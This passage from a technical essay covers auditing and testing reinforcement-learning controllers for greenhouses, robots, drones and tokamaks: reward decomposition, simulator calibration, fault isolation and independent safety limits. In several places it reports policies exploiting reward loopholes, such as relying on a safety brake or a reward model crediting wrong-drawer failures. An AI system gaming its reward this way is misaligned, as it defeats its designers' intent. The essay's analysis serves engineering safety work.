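and, when the air is more than 1.5 degrees too warm, temperature direction earns 0.05 times the vent opening minus 0.03 times the heating. A greenhouse exactly on target earns 0.10 from the two components. One that is 2 degrees too warm, with its vents fully open and its heating off, earns 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. The policies probably couldn't exploit this much, because each one could only adjust the commands of a rule-based controller by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers can avoid the problem by recording the components without training on them.

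Another way to make the score readable is to split it into profit and climate violations. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that maximises profit while holding total climate violations near a budget that the grower sets. The training program raises the penalty for violations when they exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. In a simulated lettuce greenhouse with perfect weather forecasts, the full method, which also used a different kind of network, cut violations by 19 percent and raised profit by 3 percent compared with a fixed penalty.

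### Step one: beat the rule-based controller

Bie and colleagues interpret a policy's components only if the policy earns more native reward than the benchmark's rule-based controller, which, for example, opens the vents when humidity passes 85 percent. They trained nine policies for 500,000 steps each, and all nine met this condition. The three trained on the native reward alone averaged 168.8. The three trained with the components and tomato temperature targets averaged 169.5, as did the three trained with the components and cucumber targets.

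The added components therefore did not make the native task harder to learn. But the test is lenient, since every policy starts from the rule-based commands, and van Laatum and colleagues note that tuning the rules would make the rules more competitive. In shorter runs, Bie and colleagues removed the carbon dioxide, humidity, screen and actuation components one at a time. The average score stayed between 161.0 and 162.6, compared with 162.1 for the full set. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they do not show which components matter.

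### Step two: calibrate the simulator

A component score from a simulator means little if the simulated air behaves differently from real air. Bie and colleagues calibrated their simulator on records from the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. In that contest, five teams' algorithms and a group of human growers each ran a 96-square-metre compartment for about six months (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020, *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*).

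The researchers replayed the recorded weather and commands in the simulator and compared the simulated climate with the measured one. They tried 24 sets of values for 12 physical parameters, such as air leakage and heating capacity, looking for a low value of

J = temperature error / 5 + humidity error / 20 + carbon dioxide error / 500

They rejected any set that raised the temperature error by more than 1 degree. For each compartment, they scored the candidates on half of a three-day window and checked them on the other half, so each check covered about 36 hours. The table shows how much the chosen set reduced each error. Negative numbers mean the error grew.

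| Record | Temperature (degrees) | Humidity (points) | Carbon dioxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiCU | −0.03 | 4.2 | 113 |
| Automatoes | −0.83 | 6.4 | 1,759 |
| Digilog | 0.65 | 2.2 | 63 |
| Human growers | 0.84 | 4.3 | 91 |
| Published average | 0.184 | 4.3 | 563 |

The published average counts three of the four records twice, because two ways of preparing the data gave identical results. Counting each record once gives averages of 0.16 degrees, 4.3 points and 506 parts per million. Most of the carbon dioxide improvement comes from the Automatoes record, and the other three average only 89 parts per million. On the Automatoes record, the original simulator must have been wrong by at least 1,759 parts per million, although the real compartments mostly held between 600 and 900 parts per million during the lit hours. Calibration removed this large error but made the temperature error worse.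 The formula for J favours this result because the carbon dioxide improvement counts for 3.5 points in its favour and the temperature error for 0.17 against it.

The fitted parameters do not describe the real building. The floor area was fitted as 15 square metres instead of 96, and the air height, lamp power and carbon dioxide supply all ended at the limits of their search ranges. The fitted carbon dioxide supply is 4.8 grams per hour for each square metre of the fitted floor, while the real system could deliver 15. A policy trained with the weaker supply might add too much carbon dioxide to a real compartment. Bie and colleagues treat the values as coefficients that improve the fit, not as estimates of the equipment.

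### Step three: score the real records

The researchers then calculated the same components from the greenhouse records. At first, the temperature comfort scores from the simulator and the records differed by about 5 points, mainly because the simulator summed 96 steps per day while the records had one score per day. A greenhouse that stays 2 degrees off target earns 0.06 per step, or 5.76 over 96 steps, but only 0.06 from a single daily entry. Putting both on the same scale reduced the gap to between 0.07 and 0.10.

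The carbon dioxide component still differed in sign after rescaling. Suppose a grower doses all morning with the vents closed and opens them in the afternoon. The simulator's formula rewards the morning's dosing, but a daily summary shows dosing and open vents on the same day, which looks wasteful. Humidity has a similar problem, because its daily average can look acceptable when the night was too humid and the afternoon too dry.

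Calibration reduced the average distance between the components' simulated and recorded scores by 17 percent for per-step scores and 18 percent for daily sums, but only 62 of the 112 individual comparisons improved.

The actuation proxy uses normalised commands in the simulator and mostly settings in the records. Neither version includes measured energy, although Hemming and colleagues report measured heat, electricity and carbon dioxide for every compartment. The proxy's weights also differ from real costs. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest that charged €0.30 per kilowatt-hour for weekday electricity and €0.09 for heat. At those prices, running GreenLight-Gym's lamps at their full 116 watts per square metre costs three times as much as running its heating at the full 130 watts. Before its weather adjustment,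 the proxy penalises the lamps half as much as the heating.

Bie and colleagues also varied the proxy's weight. The average burden was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.61 with a weight of 1. A penalty that worked as intended should have reduced the burden, so these results are probably mostly noise.

Finally, Bie and colleagues tested whether teams with higher component scores had grown more. For the six cucumber compartments in the first contest, the rank correlation between total component score and yield was 0.829. Of the 720 possible orderings of six teams, 42 give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, so p = 42/720 = 0.058. The correlation was only 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. They use these correlations to decide what to calibrate next, not to validate the reward.

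Much of the variation in yield came from causes the components do not cover. In the cucumber contest, one team lost harvest to connection problems and several days of very low irrigation (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019, *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*). Maree and colleagues found that plant density was the main factor for dwarf tomatoes. Yield is also a poor stand-in for profit, since the human growers in the cherry tomato contest had one of the highest yields but the lowest net profit.

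### Step four: turn each control into a short rule

The last step fits a decision tree to each control. A tree of depth four applies up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether sunlight is above a certain level, and then outputs a command. The fit, R², is the share of the variation in the policy's commands that the tree reproduces.

| Control | Trained on native reward | Trained with components |
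|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.753 | 0.764 |
| Thermal screen | 0.652 | 0.835 |
| Vents | 0.657 | 0.688 |
| Lamps | 0.631 | 0.838 |
| Blackout screen | 0.592 | 0.750 |

Bie and colleagues call this their clearest evidence about behaviour, but it comes from the uncalibrated simulator. After calibration, the average fit was 0.945 for policies trained on the native reward and 0.943 for those trained with components. The calibrated comparison should count for more, given the study's principle of calibrating first, and it shows no benefit from the components. The trees may also fit well partly because of the rule-based controller underneath the policy.

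A rule can fit well and still rely on an odd input. Wind speed was the most important input to the lamp tree under both rewards, although the rule-based controller sets the lamps by time of day and sunlight. Wind may have coincided with certain hours or weather in the simulated periods, in which case the rule would fail elsewhere.

R² also does not show where the errors fall. If a screen is fully open half the time and fully closed the other half, a tree that is completely wrong in 4 percent of the hours has an R² of 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84, even if those are the coldest hours of the winter. VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), addresses this more directly by running the tree as the controller, labeling the situations that follow with the original policy's actions, and training the tree again. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, it also gives more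 weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. Bie and colleagues report no run with a tree in control, so their fits do not show whether the rules could keep a greenhouse within its limits.

### The critic, the sensors and the crop

The training algorithm used a critic, but the audit did not compare its predictions with the returns that followed. It also split only the immediate reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a fuller decomposition, which splits the value estimate too:

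Q(s, a) = Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_humidity(s, a) + Q_energy(s, a) + …

Suppose a controller can heat at dawn or wait. In the first 15 minutes, the main difference is the energy penalty for heating. Over the whole day, heating might gain 0.9 points for comfort and 0.2 for humidity and lose 0.2 for energy. Only the value estimate split by reward component would show why the policy heats. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies reward decomposition to a grasping robot arm and a flying machine that has to land. Such explanations depend on an accurate critic, so engineers would have to check each component of its prediction separately.

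The audit also excluded state estimation. Van Laatum and colleagues assume accurate measurements in GreenLight-Gym, and their controllers receive the dry weight of the fruit, which a real greenhouse would have to estimate. *A Coupled Physics-Informed Neural Network for Greenhouse Climate State Reconstruction* (2026) estimates the indoor climate from sparse sensor readings, and reports that forecasting an unseen period was considerably harder than filling gaps in a known one. In the dwarf tomato contest, one algorithm based its watering on a scale under the pots. The team had to intervene when the algorithm mishandled the number of pots on the scale and stopped watering altogether, a failure that a perfect reward and a readable set of rules would not have prevented.

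The audit also reports no test on weather held out from training. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy on 25 unfamiliar weather records in the same greenhouse model. Combining the policy with one hour of planning scored 54 percent higher than the policy alone.

The audited policies have not been tested on a real crop, but field trials of learned greenhouse control are possible. *IGrow* (2021) reports a trial in tomato greenhouses in Liaoning, China, that compared its control strategy with expert growers. The learned strategy produced a 10 percent higher yield, and net profit rose from about €1,500 to €2,900 per greenhouse.

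## Testing the parts separately and together

The greenhouse audit examined the reward but tested neither the critic nor the sensors. Most of the other studies also focus on one part of a controller. The table compares one fault from each case.

| System | Part that failed | How researchers noticed | Test that would have caught it earlier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Written reward: a crash outscores a parked car | Scored both drives by hand | The same comparison, before training | Arithmetic on published formulas |
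| Motorway merge | Written reward: mean speed in place of travel time | True reward fell as networks grew | Score a car that stops on the ramp | Simulation |
| Drawer-opening arm | Learned reward: credit for the wrong drawer | Counted which drawer the arm opened | Compare the wrong drawer's mean score with the overall mean | Simulation, then a real arm |
| Delft racing drone | State estimator: saturated accelerometer | The drone crashed | Feed the filter readings beyond the sensor's limit | Hardware |
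| Standing humanoid | Policy: falls from rare starting poses | Guided search | The same search on every saved version | Simulation |
| Chiller plant | Value estimate: commands barely changed the predictions | Physics tests written with engineers | The same tests on the first networks | Records from a real plant |
| TCV tokamak | Probably the policy: too reliant on the simulator's details | Shape error grew on the machine | Simulate the plasma at the edge of the resistance range | Simulation and one discharge per controller |
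| Greenhouse | Simulator: wrong carbon dioxide levels | Replayed recorded commands | The same replay, before training | Simulation and greenhouse records |

None of the earlier tests requires running the finished controller on the real machine, although some need the machine's records. Only the drone and the robot arm have had both the fault and its repair tested on hardware, and the drone's trials covered just seven flights.

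A written reward is easier to test early than a reward model, because testing the model requires video from an existing policy. A reward model is also harder to repair. Luo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model Robometer by subtracting the score it gave when the instruction named the wrong drawer, but the adjusted score still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

The reward's inputs also differ between cases. In the traffic, drone and tokamak simulators, the reward function reads the exact state, so estimation errors cannot corrupt it. The chiller plant's reward uses energy and temperature readings from real meters, and the robot arm's reward is computed from images, so testing either reward also has to cover the sensors or cameras that supply its inputs.

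### Replacing one part at a time

Engineers can locate a fault by replacing one part with something more trustworthy and checking whether the failure changes:

1. Freeze the policy and repeat the failure several times, recording the readings, estimates, commands and true state.
2. Replace the state estimate with a trusted measurement and run the machine again. If the failure shrinks, the estimator contributes to it.
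3. Change the bad run as little as possible so that it ends well, and score both versions with the training reward. If the bad run scores higher, suspect the reward. If it scores lower, suspect the policy or its training.
4. Compare the critic's predictions with the returns that follow, for both the bad action and the better one. If the critic wrongly ranks the bad action first, suspect the critic. If it ranks them correctly, suspect the way the policy was trained or the conditions it trained in.
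5. Run the policy in the simulator from the same starting point. If it succeeds there, look for differences between the simulator and the machine.

The estimator comes first because a wrong position estimate would also distort the scores in the later steps. Knox and colleagues recommend the comparison in step 3 for finding loopholes in driving rewards. The comparison must use the same discount factor and end-of-run rules as training, and the corrected run must be one the machine could carry out.

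Few published driving studies contain enough information for this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with shaping rewards, and only three reported the return. The other five judged policies by other measures, such as collision rate, so readers could not tell whether the collisions came from the reward or from poor training.

### A warehouse robot that stops short

Suppose a robot has to stop with its front 2 cm from a shelf so that its arm can reach a box, but it stops 20 cm short of that point. All the numbers in this example are invented. The robot takes 10 seconds to get within 8 cm of its target, and a speed rule then makes it creep at 2 cm per second. Its score for a run is

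R = −(centimetres short) − 3 · (seconds taken) − 200 if it hits the shelf

The engineers first replace the onboard position estimate with measurements from ceiling cameras. The robot now stops 8 cm short. The onboard estimate had placed the robot 12 cm too close to the shelf, which explains the rest of the original shortfall.

Next they score the remaining failure. Stopping 8 cm short after 10 seconds earns −8 for distance and −30 for time, a total of −38. Creeping the rest of the way to the target takes 4 more seconds and earns −42. The reward is at fault because it scores the run that stops short higher. Each centimetre of creeping gains 1 point for accuracy but loses 1.5 for time.

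The engineers raise the accuracy penalty to 3 points per centimetre and retrain the policy, but the robot still stops 8 cm short. The reward now ranks the bad run (−24 − 30 = −54) below the corrected one (−42), so they turn to the policy and its training. At the point where creeping begins, the critic predicts −24 for stopping and −30 for going on. When the engineers drive the robot the rest of the way, it loses only 12 points. The critic had overestimated the loss from creeping by 18 points, probably because earlier policies had hardly ever crept, leaving almost no data to learn from.

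| Test | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ceiling cameras | 8 cm short instead of 20 | Estimator |
| Score both runs, original reward | −38 for stopping, −42 for reaching the target | Reward |
| Score both runs, new reward | −54 for stopping, −42 for reaching the target | Policy or its training |
| Drive the last 8 cm | Critic predicted −30, robot earned −12 | Critic |

With more data from the last 8 cm, the critic improves and the robot reaches its target using the ceiling cameras. The engineers then recalibrate the onboard estimator and switch it back on.

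### Passing alone, failing together

The recalibrated estimator passed a separate test on the logs of the original runs, where its remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. With that error, a robot that aims to stop 2 cm from the shelf would hit it only when the error reaches four standard deviations, about once in 30,000 runs. But the robot never came closer than 22 cm in those logs, and the sensor may be worse at close range. If the standard deviation there is 2 cm, the robot hits the shelf in about 16 percent of runs, even though the reward ranks runs correctly, the policy works with accurate positions and the estimator passed on the old data.

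The poor sensor also changes which behaviour is best. Aiming for the target now earns −42 minus an average of 32 points for collisions, or −74. Aiming 4 cm short earns about −48, because it almost never ends in a collision. A policy trained with the estimator's real errors would therefore stop short, correctly under this reward. An engineer who compared one stop 4 cm short with one lucky run to the target would wrongly blame the policy, so when outcomes vary, engineers have to compare averages over many runs.

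Two errors can also cancel. Suppose the robot had learned on the real floor with the uncorrected estimate, and a reliable contact switch had scored its arrivals. It would have learned to stop when the estimate read −10 cm, when it was actually 2 cm from the shelf. If someone then recalibrated the estimator, the robot would never get that reading and would drive into the shelf. Replacing an estimate with the true value can therefore make a machine perform worse, but this doesn't prove that the original estimate was good.

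### Doyle's counterexample

In these examples, at least one part has a flaw that a better test could have found. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle showed that a system can be fragile even when each part is the best possible for its own job.

His example combines a Kalman filter with a linear controller. The filter gives the most accurate estimate of the plant's state from noisy readings, and the controller gives the lowest average cost if the state is known exactly. Together they give the lowest average cost for the whole system. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this design treats the estimate as a noiseless measurement. That is optimal when the model of the plant is right, but it can create false confidence about what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

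A stability margin measures how wrong the model can be before the system runs out of control. One kind of margin is the range of motor strengths the system can tolerate. Engineers already knew that the controller had a guaranteed margin when it received exact measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the controller has no guaranteed margin when a filter estimates the state instead.

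A pole balanced on a moving cart roughly illustrates the reason. If the sensor measures only position, the filter has to infer speed, partly from the pushes the controller commanded. Suppose the motor pushes slightly harder than commanded. The filter has no information about this error, so it treats the extra movement as an outside disturbance and adjusts its estimate. The controller acts on that estimate through the same motor, which adds a new error, and in some designs the errors keep growing.

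*no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through Doyle's example. Let m be the motor's actual push divided by the commanded push, so that a perfect motor has m = 1. Let d be how strongly the filter responds to new readings and f how strongly the controller responds to the estimate. The system is stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d · f)

| d and f | Excess push that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
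| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% |

With exact measurements and f = 10, the same plant would be stable with any motor that delivered at least 40 percent of the commanded push. The result in the last row of the table requires extreme design choices, and many combinations of filter and controller have comfortable margins. Doyle's result means that engineers have to check the margin of each combination, because combining a good filter with a good controller does not guarantee an adequate margin.

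Reinforcement learning can also find fragile controllers. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) trained a policy on a version of Doyle's example. The optimal controller became unstable if the motor was 2 percent too weak or 0.07 percent too strong. The learned policy became unstable at 3.7 percent too weak or 1.1 percent too strong, and its cost function value was about 8 percent above the optimum. The researchers calculated the effect of each training step exactly, so noisy data did not cause the fragility. Randomly disturbing the commands during training widened the margins but somewhat reduced performance.

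Giving the policy a longer history of readings does not remove the difficulty. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower limit on the extra cost of any linear controller learned from a fixed set of recordings. The limit is high when performance depends heavily on a property of the plant that the recordings barely reveal. The proof covers linear plants, and most of the machines in the table are more complicated. But the limit applies to every method of learning a linear controller, so a better algorithm could not avoid it without better data.

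A test of the whole loop should therefore make the commands a few percent stronger and weaker, and delay them, while everything else runs normally. Testing the estimator and policy separately cannot reveal this kind of fragility.

### A new policy makes old tests out of date

Retraining one part can invalidate tests of the others. The Delft drone's accelerometer failed because the policy had learned to fly hard enough to saturate it. A critic is least reliable for actions that are rare in its data, which a retrained policy may take more often. Reward models have the same problem, because a policy trained on them produces new videos for them to score.

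*Dream2Reward* (2026) shows that a reward model can give high scores to policies that almost always fail. The study trained simulated arms on two reward models and saved each policy at many points in training. For a task that required closing a microwave, it then examined the top fifth of saved policies by model reward. These policies succeeded 0.5 percent of the time with Robo-Dopamine, the model that combines two estimates of progress, and every time with the paper's own model. The analysis covers one task and comes from the developers of the better model, but a gap this large would make Robo-Dopamine's score useless for choosing a policy for that task.

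The drawer experiments contain a less extreme example. On the policy trained only from demonstrations, Robometer gave successes a slightly higher mean score than wrong-drawer failures. On a policy that had already trained on learned rewards, it gave successes a lower mean score than wrong-drawer failures, 0.63 compared with 0.70. The second policy also worked with a different drawer layout, so its earlier training may not be the only reason for the reversal.

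A model's errors do more damage when several parts of the system rely on it. Robometer's published training recipe uses the model's scores as the reward and also ends a run when the model's estimated chance of success passes 60 percent. In one set of drawer runs, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73 percent of successes. Ending those failed runs leaves the arm no time to go back and open the correct drawer.

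### What to record and when to test again

Old test results are useful only if engineers know which policy, sensors and simulator produced them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed documenting what a learned system optimises before anyone deploys it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a document that its owners keep updating. It has six sections:

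1. System details: who runs the system, and for how long this reward applies.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures inside and outside the reward, and known cases of reward hacking.
3. Institutional interface: whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how designers chose and weighted the reward terms, and when the measurements behind them are valid.
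5. Evaluation: the tests, and how far their results apply to the deployed system.
6. Maintenance: how often to review the report, what triggers an earlier review, and a log of changes.

The triggers are especially useful for physical machines. One example from Gilbert and colleagues is a measure crossing a safety threshold. But their template is a list of questions for any system that learns from feedback, including chatbots, and does not specify tests for an estimator or a critic. A record for a physical controller could add the following.

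| Part | What to record | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Formula or model version, weights, discount factor, end-of-run rules, scores for paired good and bad runs | After any change to these; for a learned reward, also after retraining the policy |
| Estimator | Sensors, calibration dates, errors under each operating condition | After retraining the policy, or moving or replacing a sensor |
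| Policy | Training conditions, failures found, estimated failure rate | After any retraining or a change in where the machine works |
| Critic | Predicted and actual returns under each condition | After changes to the reward or policy; regularly if it chooses live commands |
| Simulator | Errors when replaying recorded commands | After changes to the simulator or major maintenance on the machine |
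| Whole loop | Results with stronger, weaker and delayed commands | After a change to any part |

Changing the simulator can shift every later score. Bie and colleagues' greenhouse policies earned about 169 points in the original simulator, and policies trained in the calibrated one earned about 89. The lower score doesn't mean the new policies are worse, because the simulated greenhouse is different. To interpret the new score, the researchers had to run the rule-based controller in the calibrated simulator too, where all the learned policies still beat it.

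A complete record can still be misleading. Liu replayed every logged action in an audit of simple simulated tasks, and notes that a successful replay confirms what happened after each action but does not show why the policy chose it. A replay also cannot rule out that the person or program keeping the log falsified it.

Formal guidance for learned controllers is still at an early stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine learning into a process for building an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to its evidence. The researchers demonstrate the process on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The process is a research proposal, so no regulator requires it for approval.

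The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. Its 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI covers systems that learn from fixed data. The agency left reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A draft concept paper from EASA (2026) includes reinforcement learning, as well as "advanced automation" in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and in September EASA still described the paper as a proposal, so engineers who build a learned flight controller have no settled specifications from the agency for this type of training.

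### Independent limits or a better reward

Some engineers would rather put a separate safety system around the policy than rely on its reward. An independent limit blocks or changes commands that could take the machine outside a permitted range. A backup controller takes over when the learned one runs into problems, as the chiller plant's old controller did when no command met the limits.

For the warehouse robot, a limit could brake whenever the distance to the shelf falls below

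v · t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and e the largest sensor error. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a 5 cm error, the limit is 10 + 25 + 5 = 40 cm. Engineers can check this rule by hand, and it prevents a collision even if the reward has the wrong sign, provided that the sensor and brakes work. By contrast, a policy trained to keep its average number of collisions within a budget can still crash on any given run.

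The same rule also makes the robot stop too far from the shelf. The robot needs to get within 2 cm, but even at the creeping speed of 2 cm per second, the limit is about 5.2 cm, nearly all of it sensor error. The robot needs a more accurate sensor, or a soft bumper that makes slow contact harmless, because a better reward cannot solve this problem.

Limits also affect training. If the brake is active while the robot learns and using it carries no penalty, the policy can save time by driving at full speed and leaving the braking to the safety system. If the brake is inactive during training, the policy does not learn to handle having its commands overruled. Liu used rules extracted from policies to restrict their actions during training, which helped some policies and harmed others. A reasonable compromise is to train with the limits active but penalize each intervention.

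A backup controller must take over while recovery is still possible. Suppose a plasma's displacement doubles every 2 milliseconds, the backup can recover from at most 2 cm, and switching takes 3 milliseconds. The displacement grows by a factor of 2.8 during the switch, so the switch has to begin before the displacement reaches 0.7 cm. The backup also needs its own sensors, because a faulty shared sensor could give both controllers wrong readings. An older controller is not always the safer choice. Anzalone's survey concludes that policies trained across many operating conditions cope better than classical controllers when the machine deteriorates.

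The strongest argument for independent limits is that rewards have been poor safety devices. None of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. When damage is severe and a separate sensor can detect it in time, a limit is easier to check than a reward, and engineers should add the limit without waiting for a perfect reward.

But limits cannot specify the whole task. A car can avoid collisions by parking on a motorway ramp, and an arm can open the wrong drawer while staying within every limit on force and speed. Preventing these failures requires a reward that measures the right outcome. Engineers should also count how often the limits take effect, because a rising count can reveal a fault in the policy, the estimator or the reward before it causes an accident.
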